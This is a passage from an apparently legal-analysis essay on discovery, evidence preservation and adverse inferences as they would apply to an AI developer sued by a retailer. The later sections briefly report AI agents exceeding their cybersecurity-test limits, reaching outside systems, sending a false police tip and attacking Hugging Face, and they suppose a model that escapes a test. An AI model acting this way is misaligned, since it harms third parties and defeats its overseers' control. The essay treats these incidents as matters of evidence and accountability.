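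Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Suppose the developer's lawyers ordered two of the 15 tests after the accident to prepare its defence. The developer can try to withhold those two, but it must say so and describe them well enough for the retailer to challenge the claim. Lawyers usually do this with a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Such logs are customary but not strictly required (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). According to the 1993 notes, a party that withholds material without notice may face sanctions and lose the protection.

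The retailer now has 13 tests and two log entries, which account for all 15. But a log that arrives just before discovery closes leaves little time to dispute it. Since 1 December 2025, amendments ordered by the US Supreme Court (2025) have required the parties to plan at the start of a case when and how they will describe what they withhold. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the aim is to reduce later disputes. Even a log that arrives on time lists only what the company found and withheld, so it won't include a test that the company's search missed.

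The developer may also object that its tests contain trade secrets. A judge can forbid disclosure altogether, but can also issue a protective order that limits who may read the material, for instance to the retailer's lawyers and experts. Under such an order, the developer can disclose secret results to those readers instead of leaving them out.

### Vouching for the answer

The retailer can send up to 25 written questions, which the developer must answer under oath. The answer to "How many times did you test model X, and when?" would give the retailer an independent total to compare with what it has received.

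Under Rule 30(b)(6), the retailer can also make the developer choose someone to testify on its behalf, normally for up to seven hours. This person must testify to what is "known or reasonably available to the organization". A witness who never worked on a test must still answer questions about it if the answers are in the test logs.

If the developer later finds a sixteenth relevant test, Rule 26(e) requires it to correct any answer that was materially incomplete. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point, since it provides only that a developer "may" amend an incident report.

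Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each response after making a "reasonable inquiry". The lawyer certifies that the initial disclosures are "complete and correct", but certifies only that an answer to a request follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. The lawyer therefore explicitly certifies the completeness of the documents that the developer picked because they help its case, but not of its answer to the request for all evaluations.

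### Forcing an answer

If the retailer suspects a gap, it must first try to resolve it with the developer. It can then file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order a proper answer. Rule 37 treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. The side that loses the motion usually pays the other's costs. If the developer disobeys the order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proven or even decide the case against it.

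A party also can't use evidence at trial that it should have disclosed earlier, unless it had a good excuse or the failure did no harm. This stops the developer from saving a favourable result as a surprise. It does little to make the developer disclose unfavourable results, because the developer never wanted to use them. If the developer withholds those, the judge has to rely on other penalties the same rule allows, such as ordering the developer to pay costs or telling the jury about the failure.

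### Qualcomm v. Broadcom

The chipmaker Qualcomm sued Broadcom in October 2005 over two patents used in video compression. Broadcom argued in its defence that Qualcomm had participated in 2002 and early 2003 in the Joint Video Team, which wrote the H.264 video standard. Participants had to disclose relevant patents and license them free or on reasonable terms, so if Broadcom was right, Qualcomm could not enforce its patents against companies that used the standard.

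Broadcom asked for all documents about Qualcomm's participation. Qualcomm promised to produce any it could find "after a reasonable search", and answered in writing that it had first attended a meeting in December 2003, after the standard came out. Two company representatives then testified falsely about its involvement. Qualcomm hadn't searched either representative's computer, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008). Broadcom's only evidence to the contrary was a mailing list from December 2002 that included the address of a Qualcomm engineer, Viji Raveendran.

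During the trial in January 2007, one of Qualcomm's lawyers searched Raveendran's laptop for the name of the list and found 21 emails. The legal team decided not to hand them over. Four days later, another Qualcomm lawyer told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had ever sent an email to the list. Raveendran admitted receiving such emails only when Broadcom's lawyer asked her directly, and Qualcomm produced the 21 emails during that day's lunch break.

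The jury sided with Broadcom. Qualcomm insisted for weeks afterwards that its search had been reasonable, but by the end of June it had searched 21 employees' email archives and found more than 46,000 documents that Broadcom had requested but never received. The trial judge ruled that Qualcomm had given up its right to enforce the two patents, though an appeals court later limited this to products that use H.264. Magistrate Judge Barbara Major, who handled the discovery dispute, held Qualcomm liable for about $8.6 million of Broadcom's legal fees, which the trial judge had already awarded on other grounds.

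Qualcomm had produced 1.2 million pages before the trial, and the missing documents came to more than 300,000 pages. Even if every page had been equally relevant, its recall would have been at most 80%. But Major called the produced pages "marginally relevant", while the missing ones destroyed Qualcomm's main argument. Recall counts every record equally, so it can be high even when the most important records are missing.

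Qualcomm also argued that Broadcom had never filed a motion to compel. Major replied that Broadcom had no reason to ask a court to order what Qualcomm had already promised to do. She noted that under the rules, Qualcomm's false assurance of completeness left its lawyers better off than an open refusal would have, because some penalties against lawyers are available only after a motion to compel.

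Major also sanctioned six of the lawyers, but the trial judge overturned those sanctions because Qualcomm's privilege had prevented the lawyers from defending themselves. The *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2010) followed a fifteen-month inquiry and cleared all six of bad faith. By one lawyer's count, 15 Qualcomm employees had assured them on 31 occasions that the company had definitely or probably not taken part. Raveendran had denied knowing whether a consultant attended the meetings for Qualcomm, despite exchanging about 118 emails with him. But nobody had checked travel records to see which employees went to the cities where the group met, and no lawyer had taken responsibility for checking that the search covered the right computers.

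Major found that the lawyer who signed Qualcomm's answers had made "a reasonable, although flawed, inquiry". His signature therefore satisfied Rule 26(g), even though the answers omitted 46,000 documents. An AI developer's lawyer could likewise sign in good faith after asking the wrong engineers.

### When a court examines the search itself

Qualcomm kept detailed records of whose computers it had searched and which search terms it had used. Broadcom could have spotted the gap from those records, but courts usually refuse to order this kind of disclosure, which lawyers call "discovery on discovery". Courts presume that each side will search honestly, and they don't want every lawsuit to lead to a second dispute about the search. The side that wants to investigate generally has to point to a specific sign that something is missing.

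The mailing list was one such sign. Another was that Qualcomm had found harmless documents from after September 2003 but none of the damaging ones from before. In the retailer's case, the sign might be a contractor's invoice for a test the developer never produced, or a gap in the numbering of its test runs. The judge could then let the retailer see the search terms, question whoever ran the search, or have the developer search again in places the retailer chooses.

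The retailer therefore needs some evidence of an omission before it can look for omissions. It can avoid part of this problem by negotiating the search terms and locations at the planning meeting that the rules require early in a case. Investigating a failed search afterwards is expensive. In the inquiry into its lawyers, Qualcomm had to review 1.6 million documents and produced about 22,500 of them.

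### The ChatGPT logs

The copyright litigation against OpenAI, which combines 16 lawsuits, raised the same question of who does the searching. The New York Times and other publishers asked for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations so they could look for answers that reproduced their work. OpenAI proposed to search the conversations itself and hand over those involving the publishers, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

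In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. She found that OpenAI had not explained how disclosure would threaten its users' privacy when a protective order already covered the material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, saying that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

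The National Law Review (2026) describes what OpenAI wanted to hand over as "cherry-picked". That is harsh if OpenAI would have searched honestly, but the publishers could not have checked. If one conversation in a million copied an article, the sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such conversations. If OpenAI's search had found only 12, the publishers would not have known about the other eight. With all 20 million, they can choose their own search terms and calculate how often copying occurs. The 20 million are still a sample of ChatGPT's conversations, so the result applies to the rest only if the sample is representative.

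In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She put off ruling on the publishers' request to penalise OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The earlier logs matter because later ones can't show how much the model copied before the change.

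The dispute over training data was slower. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) recount in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines for searching the data themselves. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching when their programs and results vanished from one machine. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the machine. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny that it had used specific works. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million separate requests.

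OpenAI now appears set to do the searching itself, using the publishers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. This will miss paraphrased articles and some excerpts that other sites republished. But the publishers know the method, so they at least know what kinds of copying it can't find.

### Barriers to evidence about AI

Most people who challenge an AI system have fewer resources than the New York Times. Cen and colleagues reviewed cases about AI and older automated systems and sorted companies' and governments' arguments against disclosure into two groups. Some arguments claim that the other side hasn't shown it needs the evidence. Others claim that disclosure would cost too much or do too much harm, however useful the evidence might be.

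| Argument | Example |
|---|---|
| A description of the method is enough | *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, 2015: a California court refused access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, partly because published papers explained how it worked |
| Existing studies are enough | *State v. Loomis*, 2016: Wisconsin's highest court allowed a secret risk score in sentencing, partly because earlier studies had found it reasonably accurate |
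| The software did not make the decision | *Mehrara v. Canada*, 2024: the government described its visa software as a display tool for officers, and the court did not order access to the officers' working notes |
| The material is a trade secret | *Kadrey v. Meta*: Meta kept the mix of training data for Llama 2 secret "for competitive reasons" |
| Disclosure would invade users' privacy | The ChatGPT logs |
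| Disclosure would cost too much | *Kadrey v. Meta*: the judge limited discovery of training data because the raw dataset was so large |

Together, these arguments can leave the person requesting evidence unable to get it. The company doesn't have to share any until they show that they need it, and they can't show that without seeing some of it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

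A New Jersey court avoided this problem in *State v. Pickett* (2021), which also concerned TrueAllele. The defence pointed to FST, a program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had revealed that it left out some weakly informative data. FST's documentation didn't mention this omission, and researchers later showed that the omission could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies supporting it, and it granted access to TrueAllele's code. But the FST code was available only because a judge in another case had ordered its disclosure.

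*Pickett* was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over source code, and courts refused access in 21 of them. That figure is weak evidence of how often a civil request to an AI developer would fail, because TrueAllele cases are criminal prosecutions, which follow different discovery rules, and source code is far more sensitive than a list of test results.

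Cen and colleagues write that challengers lack developers' expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure, as well as their models, data, documents and logs. They suggest that judges can often substitute one kind of access for another. For example, a company that won't reveal its source code might instead provide its design documents and let an expert test the system under supervision. They build this idea into a three-part test for judges, based on existing principles such as relevance, proportionality and necessity.

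Such swaps are more useful for learning how a system behaves than what its developer has left unpublished. The retailer would still need the developer's own records to find out about unpublished tests.

### Discovery as regulation

The legal scholar Diego Zambrano argued in *Discovery as Regulation* (2020) that discovery serves to regulate companies as well as to settle disputes. Congress relies on private lawsuits to enforce many of its laws, and in those cases discovery resembles an agency's power to demand documents. Zambrano thinks that forcing companies to reveal so much also changes how they behave, even those that haven't been sued yet. Cen and colleagues regard private lawsuits as a critical check on AI, especially where governments do little.

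Litigation brought many of the tobacco industry's internal documents to light. An AI developer that expects opposing lawyers to obtain its test logs has a reason to make its system card match those logs. It also has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down, so the prospect of discovery could improve safety or worsen it.

The usual objection to discovery is its cost. Broadcom's legal fees came to more than $8 million in a case it won, and a small company might have given up. Proportionality limits on discovery can protect poorer litigants from being outspent, but they can also give a rich company an excuse to withhold evidence. An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues attributes the latter concern to the scholar Linda Mullenix.

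Discovery also gives records to the opposing party, while protective orders keep much of the material from the public. According to Cen and colleagues, when courts have ordered disclosure about AI systems, clear flaws have often led to settlements. If the retailer found 11 damning tests and then settled, the developer could require the retailer to keep them confidential, and the next customer to sue would have to start discovery again.

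Discovery depends above all on someone having a valid legal claim. US courts can dismiss a lawsuit before discovery if the complaint doesn't allege enough facts, and those facts may be in the company's files. A reader who merely suspects that a system card is incomplete has probably suffered no injury to sue over. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a private litigant has to bring another claim, such as copyright infringement, and can get only the records relevant to it. For example, the publishers suing OpenAI over copied articles may learn nothing about its tests for biological weapons risks.

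### Disclosure outside the United States

English courts allow less discovery than American ones. Parties ordinarily make a reasonable search, then disclose the documents they rely on and those that help or hurt either side's case. Lawyers don't routinely question witnesses before trial. In the main business courts, parties begin with a small set of key documents and need the judge's approval for broader searches. But they must also disclose any document they know harms their case, even if nobody asks for it, whereas US rules let a developer withhold a bad result until someone requests it.

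In civil-law countries such as Germany and France, judges control the gathering of evidence, and parties have no general right to search an opponent's files. A German judge can order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but only a specific one. The retailer's request for "all evaluations of model X" would probably fail there, because the retailer would have to identify the tests it wanted and doesn't know which ones exist.

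## The duty to preserve evidence and the penalties for losing it

Litigants can use discovery to obtain only records that still exist. If the hypothetical developer had deleted the logs of 3 of its 15 relevant tests, the retailer suing it would receive the logs of only the other 12, even if it won every argument about relevance and cost. US courts therefore expect people to keep evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. Courts can punish spoliation, which means destroying, altering or failing to keep evidence that one had a duty to preserve.

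### When the duty begins

The best-known decisions come from an employment dispute. Laura Zubulake, who traded shares at the bank UBS, filed a sex discrimination complaint with a federal agency in August 2001 and sued six months later. UBS had lost more than six backup tapes of her colleagues' emails. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003) addressed whether the bank had been free to discard them.

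The duty begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. A firm doesn't usually take on the duty just because one or two employees worry that a colleague might sue. But by April 2001, four months before the complaint, almost everyone who worked with Zubulake thought she might sue. Some had begun labelling emails about her as privileged, although no lawyer was copied on them, and her supervisor later admitted that a lawsuit had been in the back of his mind. Scheindlin therefore ruled that the duty began in April.

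A company must keep one copy of each relevant document that exists when the duty begins or is created later. It need not keep every email and every backup, which Scheindlin thought would cripple large firms that are almost always in court. The duty centres on the "key players", the employees likely to have relevant information. A company can usually keep recycling backup tapes meant only for disaster recovery, unless they hold the only copies of key players' documents.

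The duty can also cover evidence that belongs to someone else. In November 1994 Mark Silvestri crashed his landlady's car into a utility pole and the airbag did not inflate. His lawyer hired two experts, one of whom warned that General Motors needed to see the car, but nobody told the company. The car stayed unrepaired for about three months, then an insurer sold it and a repair shop fixed it. General Motors learned of the accident almost three years later, when Silvestri sued.

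In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp* (Niemeyer, 2001), a federal appeals court held that someone who anticipates a lawsuit but doesn't control the evidence must tell the other side where it is or that it may be destroyed. The court upheld the dismissal of Silvestri's case, although it couldn't tell whether his side had failed to do this deliberately or through carelessness. General Motors needed measurements from many points on the crushed car to work out the speed and direction of the impact, but Silvestri's experts had taken only one measurement, and nobody recorded it. One judge disagreed with the dismissal because General Motors' own expert had testified that he had enough information to form his opinion.

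### What a litigation hold requires

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter in a foreseeable legal dispute. UBS's lawyers issued one in August 2001 and repeated it several times, but staff still deleted relevant emails.

In 2003 Scheindlin refused to tell the jury that it could hold the lost tapes against UBS. The bank had been negligent, perhaps reckless, but Zubulake couldn't show that the missing emails would have helped her. Instead, Scheindlin imposed a modest penalty, making UBS pay for Zubulake's lawyers to question several witnesses again. The new interviews revealed further deletions and emails that UBS still had but had never handed over.

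Some of the causes were mundane. The lawyers never gave the hold to one senior human resources employee and never asked another employee for her files. A third had told them she kept an "archive", meaning a folder on her computer, but the lawyers thought she meant backup tapes. Zubulake identified at least 45 deleted emails that had been found elsewhere, some almost two years after she asked for them. At least one other email was permanently lost and known only from references in other messages.

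In her 2004 decision, Scheindlin found that UBS staff had deleted emails wilfully, and she allowed the jury to infer that the lost ones would have hurt the bank. She also set out what lawyers should do beyond announcing a hold:

- Reissue it from time to time, so that new staff hear of it and others don't forget.
- Speak directly to the key players and find out how each of them stores information.
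- Ask technical staff what the systems really delete, which may differ from the written policy.
- Collect copies of relevant files from employees.
- Put the backups that the company must keep somewhere safe.

When there are too many people to interview, she suggested running a broad keyword search and saving every hit without reading it first. The lawyers can argue later about which documents to hand over.

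### Rule 37(e), step by step

Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic information. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule and the drafting committee's notes. A judge works through six questions to apply the rule.

| Question | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the information when it disappeared? | If not, the rule does not apply |
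| Is electronic information really lost? | If not, the other side can ask for it through ordinary discovery |
| Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it? | If not, no penalty |
| Can further discovery restore or replace it? | If so, the judge can order that discovery but no further measures |
| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | If so, measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm |
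| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? | If so, the judge may presume it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party |

Suppose the developer's model deletes the retailer's stock records on 1 March and the retailer threatens to sue on 5 March. The developer's system automatically erases test logs after 90 days. Nobody turns this off, and on 1 April it erases the logs of three relevant tests. By then the developer had a duty to preserve those logs, and it probably failed to take reasonable steps by leaving automatic deletion on. If a contractor still has a copy of one log, the retailer can get it from the contractor, and the judge should impose no further measures for that test.

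For the other two, the judge would ask how much the loss hurt the retailer. A modest remedy would let both sides tell the jury about the deletion. A stronger one would stop the developer from citing a favourable test that the lost logs might have contradicted. If an engineer had written, "Let them expire before the lawyers ask," the judge could find intent and impose any of the most severe penalties without separately finding that the loss hurt the retailer. But in its notes, the committee advises against severe penalties when the lost information was unimportant or a lesser measure would be enough.

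The rule requires only reasonable steps to preserve evidence, and according to the notes, judges should consider a party's resources and sophistication. A flood or a malicious attack on a storage system may excuse a loss. Breaking a separate retention rule, such as one in an AI statute, does not by itself prove that a party failed in its duty to an opponent.

### Why negligence stopped being enough

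Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that had merely been careless. The leading case was *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* (Cabranes, 2002). Residential Funding was suing DeGeorge for breach of contract and had agreed to retrieve emails from backup tapes. It produced 126 emails from January to early August 1998, two from September and none from October to December, the critical period. It gave DeGeorge the tapes only three days before the trial, and DeGeorge's contractor needed four days to find 950,000 emails from November and December. The trial judge refused to allow an adverse inference, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

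The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider, because ordinary negligence could be enough. It reasoned that lost evidence harms the other side equally whether the loss was deliberate or accidental, so the party at fault should bear the risk that the evidence would have hurt its case.

The drafters of the 2015 rule rejected that decision by name. A company that destroys a file to keep it out of court probably thought the file was damaging, but a file lost by accident might have helped the company. Telling a jury to assume that such a file was damaging could therefore affect the outcome more than the file would have. The drafters also worried about cost, because appeals courts applied different standards and companies were keeping far too much for fear of the strictest one.

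*Residential Funding* itself gives the drafters some support. DeGeorge's contractor printed about 4,000 of the emails before the trial ended. Thirty were relevant, and none seemed to damage Residential Funding. But the contractor had printed only 0.4% of the 950,000 emails, so nobody knew what most of them contained.

*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, notes that the new rule does not change the law on physical evidence. A court could still dismiss a case over a carelessly lost car if the other side could not defend itself without it. But if an AI developer lost the only copy of a model, a federal court would need to find intent, not just carelessness, before deciding the whole case against the developer on that ground. A developer whose product consists of electronic files therefore faces a much more lenient rule than the one that ended Silvestri's case.

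### Google's deleted chats

Three antitrust cases tested the new rule on Google's internal chat system. The system permanently deleted messages after 24 hours when its "history" setting was off, which was the default for all one-to-one chats. The Justice Department complained in a 2023 motion that employees had to turn the setting on for each chat they wanted to keep. When history was on, messages generally lasted between 30 days and 18 months.

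In the first case, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its control of the Android app market. After a hearing on the chats, Judge James Donato concluded that Google had intentionally failed to preserve them and had harmed its opponents' cases. He could have decided the case against Google on that basis, but in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2023) he chose to leave the inference to the jury. According to The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell the jury* (2023), the jury would hear that Google had deleted chats to keep them out of litigation and that jurors "may infer" the messages would have been unfavourable to Google.

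Epic won in December 2023. *Epic juror confirms Google's deleted chats were a factor in the verdict* (2023) reports an interview in which a juror said the deletions affected the decision. The juror also found Epic's chief executive more credible than Google's, so it is hard to say how much the deletions mattered on their own. In a 2024 order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, Donato described a "widespread understanding within the company" that staff should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation. An appeals court upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025).

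In the Justice Department's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised the market. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) notes that the missing chats took up three of the ruling's 286 pages. Mehta imposed no penalty for them, because a penalty would not have changed his conclusion that Google was liable. He added that his decision did not exonerate Google, and that a company that leaves its employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril" (Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024)).

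A week later the US government and 17 states asked for an adverse inference in a third case, about online advertising, as Law360's *Government Seeks Sanctions For Google's Chat Deletion In Ad Tech Antitrust Suit* (2024) reports. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in April 2025 that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions. But she had already found Google liable on most of the claims using the evidence that survived, so she saw no need for an adverse inference.

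| Case | Who decided liability | Response to the missing chats |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Jury | Jurors could infer that the chats were unfavourable |
| Internet search | Judge Mehta | Warning, no penalty |
| Online advertising | Judge Brinkema | Criticism, no penalty |

The two government cases show a weakness in the deterrent. Google escaped a penalty for the chats because the remaining evidence was strong enough for the court to find it liable anyway. An opponent with less evidence would need the inference more, but might also struggle to prove that the destruction was intentional. The inference matters most in cases between those extremes, and a company deciding whether to change its chat settings can't know which kind of case it will face.

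### Which AI records a hold would cover

An AI developer's evidence is scattered across systems built for other purposes, and many of these systems delete or overwrite data by default. A preservation hold after an incident would have to cover at least five kinds of record.

| Record | How it might disappear | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Training software overwrites old copies to save space | Keep the version involved and the versions before and after any fix |
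| Agent transcripts | The system deletes them after a set period | Stop the timer and keep reasoning and actions as well as final answers |
| Test logs | Staff rerun a test and replace the old file | Keep failed and abandoned runs, and contact contractors |
| Monitoring alerts | A reviewer closes an alert and the system discards it | Keep the alert and the reviewer's decision |
| Staff messages | Chats expire | Turn off deletion for everyone involved |

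AI agents also create and delete files themselves. UBS employees ignored an email telling them to preserve evidence, and an agent that deletes files from its working folder may never receive such an email. Engineers would need to remove the agent's permission to delete files or copy the files somewhere it can't reach.

The cost of storage is rarely a good excuse for losing one model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month at $20 a terabyte. Keeping a thousand checkpoints of that size would cost about $40,000 a month. A judge might consider that expense reasonable after a serious cyberattack but excessive in a dispute over one retailer's stock records.

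Developers may not hold all the evidence. The testing firm Irregular, for example, ran the environments involved in separate incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI went beyond what their cybersecurity tests allowed (Robinson, 2026). A developer that expects a lawsuit should ask such a firm to keep its logs. Under *Silvestri*, a developer that can't secure the logs should probably at least tell the other side that they exist. The victim of an incident has duties too, so a retailer planning to sue should keep its server logs and the instructions it gave the model.

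Robinson worries most that the fullest account of an incident may be in logs that an organisation neither routinely keeps nor monitors. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside systems, which it could do only because the records survived. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything. Robinson recommends that organisations decide how long to keep agent logs, and who is responsible for them, before a regulator or opponent asks. He also cautions that the usual limits of relevance and proportionality apply, so such logs are not automatically open to discovery.

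The duty starts too late to protect evidence of incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic found the false police tip in its logs 72 days after its model sent the tip. If the company had routinely deleted those logs after 60 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone had reason to expect a dispute, and Rule 37(e) would not have applied. The duty also starts too late to protect most unflattering test results. A developer that runs 40 tests and does not expect a lawsuit can generally delete the results of 28 without breaching this duty, although another law or a contract might forbid it.

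OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that litigation was unforeseeable once it learned in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But related activity had begun in May, and a litigation hold issued in July could preserve only the records that the company's systems had not yet deleted.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can also order a company to preserve particular records. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright cases against OpenAI, Judge Wang ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, and to store it separately. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round newspaper paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving conversations would have understated how often the model reproduced articles.

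OpenAI called that suspicion speculative. It also objected that the order forced it to break promises to its users, who were not parties to the case, and could conflict with privacy laws. People discuss their health, marriages and finances with ChatGPT, and anyone who deleted such a conversation would reasonably expect it to be gone. The order did not require OpenAI to show the publishers the saved chats, but storing them created a risk of theft or later disclosure. Judge Stein upheld the order in June.

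It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or software developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping any of their data. OpenAI had nothing to preserve from those developers once the model had answered.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations as of 26 September, four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with later chats from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged. A narrower order from the start, covering a random sample of deleted chats, might have shown the publishers whether deleted conversations contained more copied text than the rest, with less intrusion on users' privacy. A sample of a million deleted chats would have been enough for a fairly precise estimate.

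### Is a locked model preserved?

The outside investigators at OpenAI could not question the main model in the July attack. Suppose the hypothetical developer's research model escapes from a test and damages the retailer's systems, and the developer also puts that model out of reach. The developer encrypts the model's weights, stores them offline and forbids anyone to run them. This might be wise, since the model has already escaped once.

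The weights would be preserved, provided that they were unaltered and somebody still had the key. Rule 37(e) would not apply, because nothing would have been lost. The retailer's complaint would be about access, and the retailer could use Rule 34, which lets a party inspect and test an opponent's evidence. A judge could order the developer to let the retailer's expert run the model on an isolated computer under supervision. If the developer disobeyed, it would face the penalties for defying a discovery order.

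But if the developer kept only the weights, the retailer might not be able to reproduce what happened, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, its saved notes, the software that runs it and the settings that control randomness. The retailer would also need the original transcripts, because running the model again may produce a different result. If the model attacks in one run out of 1,000, an expert who runs it 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no attack.

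The retailer would be at an unfair disadvantage if the developer's engineers had studied the model before locking it away. They might testify that it attacked only because of a faulty instruction, and the retailer would have no way to check. General Motors was in a similar position when it had to rely on the one measurement that Silvestri's expert partly remembered. A judge could exclude the engineers' findings unless the retailer's expert could run the same tests.

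A developer could avoid much of this by storing the weights with the software and settings, giving an outside body a hash of the whole package, and confirming that the copy loads before locking it. It would also need to keep hardware that can run the model, because a lawsuit can easily outlast a generation of chips.

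## Adverse inferences and shifts in the burden of proof

When a record is missing, a court still has to decide the case. In the retailer's lawsuit, the developer's system erased the log of a test that may have shown model X exceeding its instructions. The judge could ignore the gap or count it against the developer in one of several ways. Lawyers often confuse these approaches, though each requires something very different of the developer.

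### Four devices

| Device | Effect | How the developer escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive inference | The judge or jury may conclude that the log was unfavourable | Persuade them not to, for instance by giving an innocent reason for the loss |
| Mandatory inference | They must conclude that the log was unfavourable | Defeat a condition for the inference, for instance by showing that it had no duty to keep the log |
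| Rebuttable presumption | They must treat the log as unfavourable unless the developer offers evidence that it wasn't | Produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log was harmless |
| Shift in the burden of persuasion | The developer must prove that the log was harmless | Convince them, usually that this is more likely than not |

Suppose an engineer testifies that she remembers the test and that model X passed it, and the judge thinks she is as likely to be wrong as right. The judge could decide the point either way under a permissive inference, but under a mandatory one her testimony wouldn't help the developer, because it has nothing to do with whether the developer had to keep the log.

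The last two devices give opposite results when the odds are even. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a federal civil case normally obliges the other side only to produce evidence, and leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. The engineer's testimony would meet that obligation, so the retailer would again have to prove that the log was unfavourable, and even odds wouldn't be enough. If the burden of persuasion had shifted to the developer, the developer would lose the point at even odds. California's SB 53 sets a higher standard for companies accused of retaliating against whistleblowers.

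The developer could lose the point about the log and win the lawsuit, because the retailer would still have to prove that the developer misled it and that this caused its loss.

### From a stolen jewel to a helicopter factory

The rule dates back about 300 years to *Armory v Delamirie*, which the Court of King's Bench decided on 31 July 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. When the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, the apprentice gave him only the empty socket, and the boy sued.

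In *Armory v Delamirie*, jewellers testified to the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The chief justice told the jury to award that amount unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it was of lower quality, according to the extract in Legal Action Group's *desert island judgments armory v delamirie*. This came close to shifting the burden of persuasion, though only on value. The case is also an authority for the Latin maxim that courts presume everything against someone who destroys or hides evidence.

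However, the boy already had good evidence. The socket showed that there had been a jewel and limited how big it could be, so the jury had to presume only its quality. Someone who merely suspects that a developer left a test out of its system card has no comparable evidence that the test existed.

In 1939 the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to missing witnesses. Interstate Circuit ran most of the leading cinemas in six Texas cities. In July 1934 its manager wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter. He demanded that any cinema later showing Interstate's top films charge at least 25 cents and never show them in double bills. Most of the independent cinemas that witnesses described charged 15 cents or less. The distributors went along with the restrictions, and the government accused them of an illegal agreement.

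In *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), the government had no direct proof that the distributors had agreed with one another, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought the letters they had received and their similar responses suggested an agreement. It was then up to the distributors to explain. They called local managers as witnesses, but not the senior officials with authority to decide. The Court said that a party that offers weak evidence when it has strong evidence invites the conclusion that the strong evidence would have hurt it, and that silence then becomes "evidence of the most convincing character". Three justices dissented, arguing that each distributor could lawfully have accepted the terms for its own reasons. The majority used the distributors' silence to strengthen a case that the government had already begun to prove.

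In *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (*UAW v. NLRB*), a federal appeals court ordered the National Labor Relations Board to use the adverse inference rule (Wright, 1972). Gyrodyne, a helicopter manufacturer, had dismissed about 30 union members during a recruitment campaign in 1964 and said it was cutting costs. That defence would have failed if Gyrodyne had hired replacements, so lawyers for the Board, which hears such complaints, subpoenaed its hiring records. Gyrodyne never produced them. The company president testified that nobody had replaced the workers. The Board's trial examiner believed him, and the Board dismissed the complaint.

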